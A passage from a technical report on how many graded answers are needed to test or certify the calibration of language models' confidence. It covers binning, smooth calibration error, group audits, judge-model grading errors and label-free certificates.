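The evaluator doesn't need to assume smoothness if the model can state only 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. In a few thousand answers, the most common of these 21 values each appear hundreds of times. The evaluator can count the right answers at each value and compare the count with a binomial distribution. Testing each value with a false-alarm rate of 0.05/21, or about 0.24%, keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Lee and colleagues use a binomial test for predictors with few distinct outputs, and they trace another test, based on the Brier score, to Spiegelhalter in 1986.

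A short calculation shows that calibration is testable in this case for every population. Suppose there are $k$ possible values and a share $q_c$ of answers has confidence $c$. The contribution of $c$ to the ECE is the absolute value of an average over all $n$ answers, in which answers with other confidences count as zero. The standard error of that average is at most $\sqrt{q_c/n}$. The estimated ECE therefore differs from the true one, on average, by at most

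$$\sum_c \sqrt{q_c/n} \;\le\; \sqrt{k/n}.$$

With 21 values and 10,000 answers, the bound is 0.046. Each rare value has little effect on the ECE, because a value that accounts for 0.1% of answers can add at most 0.001. But if a developer records confidence to six decimal places, $k$ is about a million and the bound is 10, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1.

A large number of confidence values is an obstacle for any test, not just a weakness of this calculation. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compares a calibrated model that uses many equally common values with models that are always right at some values and always wrong at the others. The models' data look the same until some value repeats. As in the birthday paradox, a repeat among $k$ values becomes likely only after about $\sqrt{k}$ answers, or roughly 1,000 answers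 for a million values.

Verbalized confidence is therefore easier to test than token probabilities, and so is agreement among a fixed number of samples, which can take at most 17 values when there are 16 samples. Signals that are easy to test aren't necessarily well calibrated. Verbalized confidence had the largest error of the three signals that Matta and colleagues compared. A developer can make token probabilities easier to test by rounding them to the nearest five percentage points, but the test result then applies to the rounded confidences, so users should see those instead of the originals.

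### Recalibration with a guarantee needs bins

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, study the closely related question of which methods of adjusting confidence can guarantee calibration for every population. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling adjust confidences with a fitted increasing curve, so confidences that were different stay different. Histogram binning instead gives every answer in a bin the accuracy observed in that bin as its new confidence, which leaves at most as many distinct values as there are bins.

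Gupta and colleagues prove that methods of the curve-fitting kind cannot give a distribution-free guarantee. Suppose the new confidence were always within $\varepsilon$ of the true accuracy at that confidence, with probability $1-\alpha$. Then the range from $\varepsilon$ below it to $\varepsilon$ above it would be a valid interval for that accuracy. But if no two confidences coincide, a valid interval must also contain the grade itself, 0 or 1, with probability $1-\alpha$. (This extends Barber's argument about single questions.) For some populations, such intervals have an average width of at least $0.5-\alpha$, so

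$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{0.5-\alpha}{2}.$$

At $\alpha=0.1$, the guaranteed error cannot fall below 0.2, however much data the developer collects. Temperature scaling may still work well in practice, but only for populations that its curve fits.

Binning avoids this limit. With $B$ bins fixed in advance, the true accuracy $\pi_b$ and the observed accuracy $\hat\pi_b$ satisfy, for all bins at once and with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

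$$|\pi_b-\hat\pi_b| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_b\ln(3B/\alpha)}{n_b}}+\frac{3\ln(3B/\alpha)}{n_b},$$

where $\hat V_b$ is the variance of the grades in the bin. With ten bins of 1,000 answers each and $\alpha=0.1$, the bound is 0.066 for a bin with 70% accuracy and 0.028 for one with 99%. Gupta and colleagues recommend choosing the bin edges so that each bin holds about the same number of answers, since a nearly empty bin has a very loose bound. The drawback of binning is that it erases all differences in confidence within a bin.

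Binning guarantees only approximate calibration, and a test of perfect calibration can detect the remaining error. Lee and colleagues applied histogram binning to nine image classifiers and tested them on 8,000 or 40,000 fresh images. The binomial test rejected perfect calibration for all nine, although their raw ECE was only 0.46% to 2.77%. With that much data, the test can detect errors that few users would care about, so a useful calibration claim needs a tolerance.

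### Measures that change little when confidence does

A tiny change in confidence can cause a large change in ECE. In the minutes-and-hours example, every answer has confidence 0.8 and the ECE is zero. If the confidence falls to 0.7999 for time conversions and rises to 0.8001 for everything else, all the answers at 0.7999 are wrong and all those at 0.8001 are right. The ECE becomes 0.32, although no confidence has changed by more than 0.0001.

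*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) introduced a more stable measure, the average amount by which the confidences would have to move to become perfectly calibrated:

$$\mathrm{dCE}(C)=\inf_{C' \text{ calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|C(X)-C'(X)|.$$

In the example, moving every confidence back to 0.8 restores calibration, so this distance to calibration is at most 0.0001. In general, moving the confidences by $\varepsilon$ on average changes the distance by at most $\varepsilon$, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out.

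The confidences and grades don't determine this distance, because models at different distances can produce the same data. Suppose half of a model's answers have confidence 0.4, the other half have 0.6, and accuracy is 50% at both values. If the model has an even chance of being right on every question, the only calibrated confidence is 0.5 throughout, so the distance is 0.1. If each answer is instead definitely right or definitely wrong, a smaller correction is enough. We can raise a tenth of the answers at 0.4 to 0.6, choosing only right ones, and lower a tenth of the answers originally at 0.6 to 0.4, choosing only wrong ones. Accuracy is then 40% at 0.4 and 60% at 0.6, and the average change in confidence is 0.02, so the distance is at most 0.02.

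Using the questions as well doesn't solve the problem for a chatbot. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) proves that the number of answers needed to estimate the distance then grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of distinct questions.

The smooth calibration error is a testable substitute. It is defined as

$$\mathrm{smCE}=\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[w(C)\,(Y-C)\big],$$

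where $w$ can be any function of confidence with values between −1 and 1 and a slope no steeper than 1. Without the limit on slope, the maximum would be the ECE: the best weight is +1 wherever the model is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident, so errors in both directions add up. With the limit, neighboring confidences get nearly the same weight and alternating errors cancel. In the example with confidences of 0.4 and 0.6, the ECE is 0.1 and the smooth error is 0.01. In the example with billionth-wide slivers, the ECE is again 0.1, but the smooth error is almost zero.

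An evaluator can estimate the smooth error to within $\varepsilon$ from a number of answers proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, whatever the population. A claim that it lies below some tolerance is therefore testable even for token probabilities. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, give a short proof that it is within a factor of 2 of the smallest distance to calibration that fits the confidences and grades. The true distance may be much larger, but it satisfies

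$$\mathrm{dCE} \le 4\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{smCE}}.$$

To guarantee a distance of at most 0.05 in this way, the smooth error has to be below 0.00008, and measuring it that precisely would take on the order of 100 million answers. No other method based on confidences and grades alone can avoid the square root. (Distance to multicalibration extends the idea to many groups at once.)

### Harm to people who act on confidence

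Decisions based on a model's confidence can be wrong even when its smooth calibration error is small. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it assigns confidence 0.4999 to the right answers and 0.5001 to the wrong ones. The distance to calibration is at most 0.0001, but a user who accepts only answers with confidence above 0.5 will accept every wrong answer and reject every right one.

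Calibration decision loss measures this kind of harm. It is the largest average improvement that any user could gain by remapping the confidences before acting on them:

$$\mathrm{CDL}_{\mathcal K}=\sup_{\ell,\ \kappa\in\mathcal K}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(C,Y)-\ell(\kappa(C),Y)\big].$$

Here $\kappa$ is a remapping from an allowed family $\mathcal K$, and $\ell$ is a proper loss, meaning its average is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. The Brier score is an example. Anyone who takes the best action for the stated probability has a loss of this form. If the confidences are calibrated, no remapping helps any user, so the decision loss is zero.

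If $\mathcal K$ contains every possible remapping, the decision loss lies between $\mathrm{ECE}^2$ and $2\,\mathrm{ECE}$, so it is as untestable as ECE. Allowing only Lipschitz remappings, whose slope is at most 1, does not make it testable, although the same limit on the weights makes the smooth calibration error testable. Gopalan and colleagues prove in their November 2025 paper that, even with this restriction, no finite number of graded answers can reliably distinguish calibrated models from all those with a decision loss above 1/8.

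A remapping with a gentle slope can stay close to 0.5, slightly above it at some confidences and slightly below it at others. A user whose threshold for acting is 0.5 changes her decision at each crossing. Gentle remappings can therefore produce any pattern of decisions on any finite set of confidences, so the resulting accept-or-reject rules have infinite VC dimension. In general, if the rules from thresholding the remappings have VC dimension $d$, a test needs at least on the order of $\sqrt d$ answers, and about $d/\varepsilon^2$ are enough, apart from a logarithmic factor.

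Testing becomes possible if remappings must be monotone, meaning that they never reverse the order of two confidences. Each decision rule is then a single cutoff, and the class of such rules has VC dimension 1. This version also detects the error in the example above, because the user's mistakes fall from 100% to 50% if she lowers her cutoff to accept everything. Rossellini and colleagues had already bounded this loss by the largest error over any interval of confidences. The 2025 paper also allows rules that accept answers in up to $r$ separate ranges of confidence, and testing with these rules takes a number of answers proportional to $r$.

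Another repair keeps the Lipschitz remappings but considers only losses that change gradually with the stated confidence. The decision loss then lies between $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{smCE}^2$ and $6\,\mathrm{smCE}$, so it is testable. But this leaves out users who accept or reject answers at a sharp cutoff, a common way to use confidence. The monotone version covers them, and its restriction is mild because few people would trust an answer less when its confidence was higher.

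### A confidence interval for the error

To certify calibration, a developer needs an upper limit on the error. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, construct an interval for the squared ECE, the average of the squared gap $r(C)^2$. The square root of the squared ECE is never smaller than the ordinary ECE, so the square root of the interval's upper end is also an upper limit on the ordinary ECE.

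Their estimate is nearly the same as T-Cal's statistic. With $m$ bins, its random error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ if the model is miscalibrated and faster, like $\sqrt m/n$, if it is calibrated. The method first builds an interval for the miscalibrated case, adjusted to contain no negative values. It then adds zero to the interval if the estimate is small enough to be consistent with calibration.

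The interval is valid only if the error curve is smooth, as for T-Cal. The confidences must also spread over the whole range, so that as the sample grows, every bin fills up but no bin keeps a fixed share of the answers. Finally, the number of bins must grow faster than $n^{1/(4s)}$, so that few errors cancel within bins, but slower than $n$. At $s=1$ this allows any growth rate between $n^{1/4}$ and $n$, but at $s=0.25$ or below no rate meets both limits. Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees the stated coverage only in the limit of large samples. In simulations with 100 cases, though, the 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time.

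Evaluators often use the bootstrap instead, which recomputes the error on resampled versions of the test set. In the same simulations, bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often when the error was small. The two methods also gave different results for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. The bootstrap interval for the error ran from 2.97% to 11.30%, which suggests miscalibration, while the new one ran from 0 to 8.27%. Sun and colleagues argue that a developer can call a model indistinguishable from a calibrated one if its interval reaches zero. That is true for these data, but nobody could certify the model at a tolerance of 5%, because the interval's upper limit is 8.27%.

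The test cases must also be new to the model. Sun and colleagues tested an image classifier that had memorized its training images. The estimated error fell when they mixed those images into the test set, and it was close to zero when they used only those images. They warn that the training data of recent large models may include much of the data evaluators test on.

The method was also tried on four small open-weight language models, which stated their confidence on 100 multiple-choice questions about business ethics. The usual ECE with 20 bins was 37.3% for Llama-2-7b-chat and 13.9%, 9.0% and 7.2% for three newer models, but the new method detected significant miscalibration only in Llama-2. Chance could explain much of the error in the two models with the lowest ECE. If a calibrated model's 100 answers fell evenly into five bins with accuracy near 70%, its ECE would average about 8%.

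But verbalized confidence doesn't meet the conditions for this interval. A model that keeps answering "80%" puts a fixed share of its answers into one bin, no matter how narrow the bins become. For such a model, counting correct answers at each stated value is simpler and needs no smoothness assumption.

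## How many graded answers does it take to check one named group?

Showing that a model's confident answers in a group are rarely wrong takes as few as 59 graded answers. Checking the group's overall calibration gap takes about 500 to 700, and checking the gap at every confidence level takes several thousand. These figures assume that the answers are independent and the grades are correct, but real evaluations often meet neither condition.

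### Errors above a confidence threshold

Suppose a hospital lets a model answer medical questions unaided whenever its confidence is at least 0.9, provided that at most 5% of those answers are wrong. An evaluator grades a random sample of these answers. If the true error rate were above 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ answers would be less than $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n=59$. So if 59 sampled answers contain no errors, the evaluator can conclude at the 95% confidence level that the error rate is at most 5%.

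If the evaluator allows up to $k$ errors, the required $n$ is the smallest that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,r^i(1-r)^{n-i}\le\delta,$$

where $r$ is the largest acceptable error rate and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. For $r=\delta=0.05$ this gives 93 answers with one error, 124 with two and 181 with four. Engineers know the calculation as Wilks' formula. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists the same 59 for bounding contamination levels, and 299 where the limit is 1% instead of 5%. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) gives an equivalent equation based on the beta distribution.

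The smallest test is the hardest for a model within the limit to pass. A model with a true error rate of 1%, well below the limit, gets through 59 answers without an error only 55% of the time. It passes the 93-answer version 76% of the time and the 181-answer version 96% of the time. The evaluator has to choose one version beforehand, because starting with 59 answers and continuing to 93 after seeing one error raises the chance of passing a model with a 5% error rate from just under 5% to 7.5%.

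Answers below the confidence threshold don't need to be graded, since confidence is known before grading. But the claim is weaker than calibration, because a model that is right 99% of the time when its confidence is 90% passes easily, despite being underconfident by nine percentage points.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) applies this kind of certificate to eleven open-weight models on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). For each model and test, it uses the same 200 graded questions to choose a confidence threshold and to bound the error rate above it. Trying several thresholds on the same grades makes it more likely that one will look good by chance, so the method divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds tried.

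With a limit of 20% errors, only three of the 22 model-test pairs received a certificate, and with a limit of 10% none did. The 10% result reflects the sample size more than the models. To be certified at 10% when its threshold accepts all 200 answers, a model can get at most 12 wrong, or at most 8 if the evaluator tries 20 thresholds. The best model, Qwen2.5-14B, got 8.2% of the science test questions wrong, which would mean about 16 errors in 200. By the normal approximation, an evaluator would need about 1,600 accepted answers to have an 80% chance of showing that an error rate of 8.2% is below 10%, even with a single threshold. Failure to receive a certificate is therefore poor evidence that a model exceeds the limit. Gemma3-12B got no certificate at 20% on the science test, although only 10.8% of its test answers were wrong.

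A certificate also holds only for the group its answers came from. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on the science questions to the misconception questions, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

### The overall calibration gap

To estimate a group's calibration gap, the evaluator subtracts the confidence from the grade for each answer, $U_i=Y_i-C_i$, and averages the results. The average has standard error $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $U$. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To catch a true gap of size $d$ with 80% power, $d$ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that point, which gives

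$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}.$$

If every answer has confidence 0.8 and the model is close to calibrated, $\sigma^2=0.8\times0.2=0.16$. Detecting a five-point gap then takes about 500 answers.

Certifying takes more. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, and all of it has to fit within the tolerance $\varepsilon$. If the true gap is zero, the interval fits 80% of the time when

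$$n=\frac{(1.96+1.28)^2\,\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

or about 670 answers for a tolerance of five points. The 1.28 replaces 0.84 because the estimate can now miss on either side. A true gap of exactly zero is also the easiest case. If the model is really overconfident by two points, only three points of room remain and the number rises to about 1,400.

| Typical confidence | Detect 5 points | Certify within 5 points | Detect 2 points | Certify within 2 points |
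|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 780 | 1,050 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 670 | 3,100 | 4,200 |
| 0.95 | 150 | 200 | 930 | 1,250 |

A five-point gap between confidence and accuracy matters much more in the bottom row, even though checking for it there takes few graded answers. A model with 95% confidence and 90% accuracy makes twice as many errors as its confidence implies. A tolerance of two points is more sensible for very confident models.

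When confidence varies within the group, $\sigma^2$ is the Brier score minus the squared gap. A model whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well has a lower Brier score, so measuring its gap takes fewer graded answers.

The normal approximation behind these formulas is inaccurate for small groups and for accuracies near 0% or 100%. If 20 out of 20 answers are right, the textbook interval for accuracy has zero width, while the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval, which is computed from the binomial distribution, runs from 83% to 100%. When confidences differ within a group, no single binomial distribution applies, but the evaluator can simulate the usual range for the number of right answers, as T-Cal does for its thresholds.

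### The gap at every confidence level

Errors within a group can cancel, leaving an overall gap of zero. Suppose half of a group's answers have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.7, and the other half have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8. The overall gap is zero, but the model is overconfident in the second half, the answers users are most likely to trust.

Detecting a five-point calibration error at each of ten confidence levels takes about 500 answers per level, or around 5,000 in all. If the ten tests have to share the 5% false-alarm rate, each level needs about 850 answers, or 8,500 in all. Both totals assume that the evaluator can collect equally many answers at every level. In a random sample of 5,000, a level that accounts for 2% of the group's answers would have only about 100.

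Medical statisticians often fit a smooth calibration curve instead, which borrows information from neighboring levels. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 studies, each with 100 patients, of a perfectly calibrated model that predicts whether covid-19 patients will deteriorate. At a predicted risk of 0.9, the fitted curves still put the observed risk anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.

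For the same model, Riley and colleagues calculated that 423 patients are enough to estimate the overall ratio of observed to expected events with a precision of about five points. Estimating the calibration slope with a confidence interval 0.3 wide takes 949 patients. The slope is 1 for a calibrated model and below 1 when predictions are too extreme. With 949 patients, the calibration curves from repeated studies still spread over 5 to 15 points at most predicted risks. An interval 0.2 wide takes 2,137 patients and narrows the spread only to 5 to 10 points, and they considered the larger sample hard to justify given the cost. A common rule of thumb, at least 200 events and 200 non-events, requires 466 patients here and leaves a spread of 15 to 20 points.

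Fitting a curve or slope requires fewer graded answers because it assumes a shape for the relationship between confidence and accuracy. A language model that is well calibrated when it states 75% or 85% confidence, but badly off at 80%, the number it gives by default, would break that assumption, and a slope could miss the error entirely.

The evaluator can also choose which answers to grade by their confidence. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, divided GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions into confidence ranges, sampled some from each, and weighted the results by the size of each range. This works even when confidence is miscalibrated, since confidence only sorts the answers. With 200 grades in proportion to the size of each range, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points. With equal numbers from each range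 it was 4.56, because many grades went to ranges containing few answers. (A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8.)

Mean confidence over all 8,000 answers is known without grading, so these are also the errors in the overall gap. Proportional sampling is therefore better for estimating the overall gap, but equal sampling is better for checking whether the model's rare low confidences are right.

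### Small groups and many groups

All these numbers are for answers inside the group. If a group makes up 2% of users' questions, a random sample needs about 25,000 answers to include 500 from that group. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives a medical example with 20,413 patients, about 2% of them Asian. A random sample of 511, the recommended minimum for building the medical model, would include about 13 Asian patients. With 13 answers from a language model and accuracy near 80%, the estimated gap would be uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way.

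Auditors therefore oversample small groups, taking 500 questions from each group whatever its size. They then have to weight each group by its real share of the population when they compute the overall average. The questions within each group should still be a random sample of what that group asks, because 500 Swahili questions written for a test may not represent the questions Swahili speakers ask.

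Testing several groups again raises the chance of a false alarm. If 20 groups are all calibrated and each has its own independent test at a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction gives each test a rate of 0.05/20, or 0.25%, which raises 1.96 in the formula to 3.02 and the sample from 500 to about 960 per group. Twenty groups then take about 19,000 answers. Holm's method is slightly more sensitive and requires no more answers. It applies the strictest threshold only to the group with the most extreme result and loosens it step by step for the others. Two software packages for evaluators include Holm's method: *evalci* (2026) and *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox built for medical images.

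Certifying all 20 groups at once requires no correction to the individual intervals, because a developer wrongly makes the joint claim only if a group outside the tolerance passes its own check. But every group must pass, and for an 80% chance that all 20 do, each must pass about 99% of the time. This takes around 1,300 answers per group if all the true gaps are zero.

### Estimated ECE makes small groups look worse

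Auditors often compare groups by their estimated expected calibration error (ECE), and this puts small groups at a disadvantage. ECE uses absolute differences, so chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of canceling. If a perfectly calibrated model has $n_b$ answers in a bin at confidence $p$, the expected absolute gap in that bin is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi\,n_b}}.$$

When a model is perfectly calibrated, its measured accuracy in a bin still differs from its confidence by chance. At confidence 0.8, the average absolute difference is about 0.07 with 20 answers per bin and 0.014 with 500. A minority language with 20 answers in each bin would therefore seem five times worse calibrated than a majority language with 500, even though the model is perfectly calibrated in both.

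*Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) compared a skin image classifier's calibration for light-skinned and dark-skinned people. Calibration measures appeared to favor light-skinned people, but the differences disappeared when the researchers cut the larger group to the size of the smaller one. Matching sizes makes the comparison fair but discards data, so a small real difference could have disappeared too.

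The bias is smaller when the model is miscalibrated, because sampling noise seldom reverses the measured sign of a large true gap. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured a language model's ECE on random subsets of 771 sentences from WinoBias, a test of gender bias. The average fell only from 0.263 with 50 sentences to 0.240 with 500, while the standard deviation between subsets fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The 0.008 somewhat understates how much ECE would vary between independent samples of 500, because two subsets of 500 out of 771 share most of their sentences.

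There is no general sample size at which the bias can be ignored. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) found almost no bias at 500 cases in its benchmark. But a calibrated model with 0.8 confidence in every answer would have an average estimated ECE of about 0.055 if its 500 answers were divided equally among 15 bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the bias is larger for better-calibrated models.

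Debiasing subtracts an estimate of this excess. For the squared gap in a bin with observed accuracy $\bar y_b$, the correction is $\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)/(n_b-1)$, the same form as for repeated answers to one question. Ordinary ECE has no such simple formula. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposed an approximate correction, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes as a simulation. The evaluator redraws each bin's accuracy many times from a normal distribution around the observed value, recomputes ECE each time, and subtracts the average increase.

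Debiased values can be negative. If 15 of 20 answers with confidence 0.8 are right, the squared gap is 0.0025, and subtracting the correction of about 0.0099 gives about −0.0074. An evaluator who averages over many groups should keep negative values, because replacing them with zero would bring back part of the bias.

Debiasing does not reduce the noise. With 20 answers, the standard error of the gap is still about nine points. For a single named group, it is simpler to report the signed gap with an exact interval than to use the large-sample interval that Sun and colleagues derived for squared ECE. The signed gap needs no debiasing at any sample size.

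### Questions are the units, not answers

Because repeated answers to one question are not independent, asking 100 questions five times each gives less information than asking 500 questions once. Survey statisticians express the loss as the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as

$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+\rho(m-1),$$

where $m$ is the number of answers per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With five answers each and $\rho=0.5$, the design effect is 3, and 500 answers are worth about 167 independent ones. To match 500 single questions, the evaluator would have to ask 300 questions five times each. Repeats were essential for estimating the model's chance on each question, but for a group's average gap it is almost always better to spend the grades on new questions.

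The same problem arises when several questions share a reading passage, or when a test contains the same question translated into many languages. For these cases *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors. If $\bar U$ is the average gap over $n$ answers, the clustered standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(U_i-\bar U)\Big)^2},$$

where each cluster $c$ is one question, or one passage, with all its answers. If the answers in a cluster always agree, each cluster counts as one observation. If they are unrelated, the formula gives the ordinary standard error. It tends to understate the uncertainty when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum. *evalci* handles clusters by resampling whole questions.

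Treating repeated answers as independent can also make a calibrated model fail a test. Some tests, such as T-Cal, multiply the errors of two different answers. If both answers are to the same question, their errors tend to go in the same direction, so the product is positive on average. Dey and colleagues show that this shift is as large as the chance variation the test is meant to detect, so adding questions does not remove it. Their audit first averages the errors within each question, then multiplies only averages from different questions.

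### Wrong grades

Grading errors can create a calibration gap where none exists. Many evaluations use a second language model as the grader, or judge. Suppose the judge is correct 90% of the time, on right and wrong answers alike, and the model is perfectly calibrated with confidence 0.8. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so the measured accuracy is

$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74.$$

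The model appears overconfident by six points, and collecting more grades from the same judge only makes the evaluator more certain of this wrong conclusion. The size of the false gap also depends on the model's accuracy in the group. The same judge creates no gap for a group where the model is calibrated at 0.5, so an evaluator could report a difference in calibration between two groups when there is none.

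Threshold certificates are even more sensitive to grading errors. If graders mark 2% of right answers wrong, a model that makes no errors passes the 59-answer test only 30% of the time. If graders accept a fifth of wrong answers, a certificate that the error rate is at most 5% guarantees only that it is at most 6.25%.

A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, can correct the average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judges. If the judge accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, and its overall acceptance rate is $q$, the accuracy is

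$$\theta=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

In the example, $(0.74-0.1)/(0.9-0.1)=0.8$, the correct value. But people have to grade some of the same answers to estimate $s$ and $f$, and errors in those estimates carry over into the result. Dividing by $s-f$ magnifies these errors when the judge hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

The resulting uncertainty can be very large. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compared two conditions of an experiment with 300 answers each and estimated the judge's error rates from 288 audited answers. After correction, the interval for the difference ran from −0.146 to +0.197. A larger audit would narrow the interval, but the correction would still assume that the judge errs at the same rates on audited and unaudited answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that error rates measured on one model's answers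 may not hold for another's. Measuring them in English and applying them to Swahili seems at least as risky. To estimate a gap at every confidence level, the evaluator would also have to know whether the judge's error rates change with the confidence of the answer.

### Saving human grades

If people have to check the judge anyway, they might do better to grade the model's answers directly. Choi and colleagues worked out when a judge saves human grades. At equal precision and with unlimited free judge verdicts, direct grading takes

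$$\eta=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)(s-f)^2}{\big[\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)}+(1-\theta)\sqrt{f(1-f)}\,\big]^2}$$

times as many human grades as the corrected judge. For the 90% judge at accuracy 0.8, $\eta$ is 1.14, a saving of only 12%.

Choi and colleagues then had eight models judge one another on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions. The ratio exceeded 1 for only 6 of the 56 pairs, with a maximum of 1.45, and for no pairs on MMMU-Pro, which adds images. A judge's agreement with the answer key was a poor guide to whether it would reduce the number of human grades needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would take four times as many human grades as having no judge. GPT-5.5 was right on about 80% of these questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been correct about 80% of the time. When they included the price of the verdicts,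 the six favorable pairs saved money only if a human grade cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pair. Even these figures make the judges look better than they are, because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure $f$.

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge differently. The judge grades a large number $N$ of answers, people grade a random sample of $n$ others, and the judge grades those too. With $\hat Y$ for the judge's grade, the estimate of accuracy is

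$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-\hat Y_j).$$

The second average measures how far the judge is off and corrects the first. This makes the estimate unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as people correctly graded a random sample from the same group. The estimate's variance is $\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)/N+\mathrm{Var}(Y-\hat Y)/n$, so it requires fewer human grades only if the judge's errors vary less than the grades.

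When the model's accuracy is 0.8 and the judge is correct 90% of the time, the difference between the human grade and the judge's verdict has variance $\mathrm{Var}(Y-\hat Y) = 0.096$, compared with 0.16 for the human grades. With 5,000 judge verdicts, about 340 human grades then give the same precision as 500 human grades alone. If the judge is correct only 80% of the time, the variance rises to 0.186, and matching that precision takes about 580 human grades even with unlimited verdicts. Refined versions of the method give a poor judge less weight, but that weight is uncertain when there are few human grades.

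Dey and colleagues found the same range of outcomes when they used this method to compare two ways of adjusting confidence. Compared with using human labels alone, the standard deviation of the estimate fell by 20% with an ideal predictor of correctness, stayed the same with an uninformative one and rose by 30% with one whose predictions were reversed. Offsetting that 30% rise would take 70% more labels.

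### Certificates from contradictions

*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) describes a method that uses no graded answers. The model is asked logically related questions, and its confidences are checked for combinations that cannot all be right. Suppose a model gives an average probability of 0.8 to each of the statements "this article is about sport" and "this article is not about sport". Exactly one of the two is true of each article, so their true frequencies add up to 1, while the stated probabilities add up to 1.6. The average calibration error over the two questions is therefore at least 0.3, whatever the articles are about.

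Counting contradictions doesn't measure ordinary calibration error, because contradictions on individual articles can cancel out on average. If half of the articles are about sport, a model could give "sport" a probability of 0 or 1, always correctly, and "not sport" a probability of 0.5 every time. The two probabilities would never add up to 1, but both would be perfectly calibrated. Kato's method looks for a betting strategy against the model's stated probabilities that would profit on average even if every article turned out in the least favorable way. Each bet may depend only on the model's answer to that question and must change gradually with it. The average profit, less an allowance for chance, is a lower bound on the calibration error.

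In a preregistered study, four models classified news articles and encyclopedia entries. One of the eight model-dataset pairs failed a pilot criterion for collecting more data. The other seven yielded positive certificates, from 0.029 to 0.194, with 95% joint confidence. Each became positive after 170 to 1,580 items, and checking the results continuously did not invalidate them. The certificates were about half to nine-tenths as large as the calibration errors estimated with labels. They reduce grading but not computation, because the model had to answer a set of related questions about each item, giving 12 probabilities for a news article and 47 for an encyclopedia entry.

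An evaluator could run the method on one group's questions when nobody is available to grade the answers, and a positive result would refute calibration for that group. The result would not show which answer is miscalibrated. In the sport example, either question might be perfectly calibrated while the other accounts for all the error. A certificate of zero means only that the method did not refute calibration. If a model gives 0.9 to "sport" and 0.1 to "not sport" for every article, its probabilities are consistent even if none of the articles is about sport.

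## Can calibration be checked across many overlapping groups at once?

One random sample of graded answers can check many overlapping groups at once, because each answer counts toward every group that contains it. Adding groups barely raises the required sample size if the evaluator weights each group's error by the group's size. A finite sample cannot measure how far the confidences would have to move to become calibrated in every group. The evaluator can measure something close to that distance by also checking the intersections of groups, but the number of intersections can double with each added group.

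### Weighting each group by its size

The multicalibration error summarizes a model's calibration in a whole family of groups $\mathcal G$ by its worst group. If the confidence takes the values $v$, it is

$$\mathrm{MC}=\max_{G\in\mathcal G}\ \sum_{v}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{X\in G\}\,\mathbf 1\{C=v\}\,(Y-v)\big]\Big| \;=\; \max_{G\in\mathcal G}\ P(X\in G)\cdot\mathrm{ECE}_G,$$

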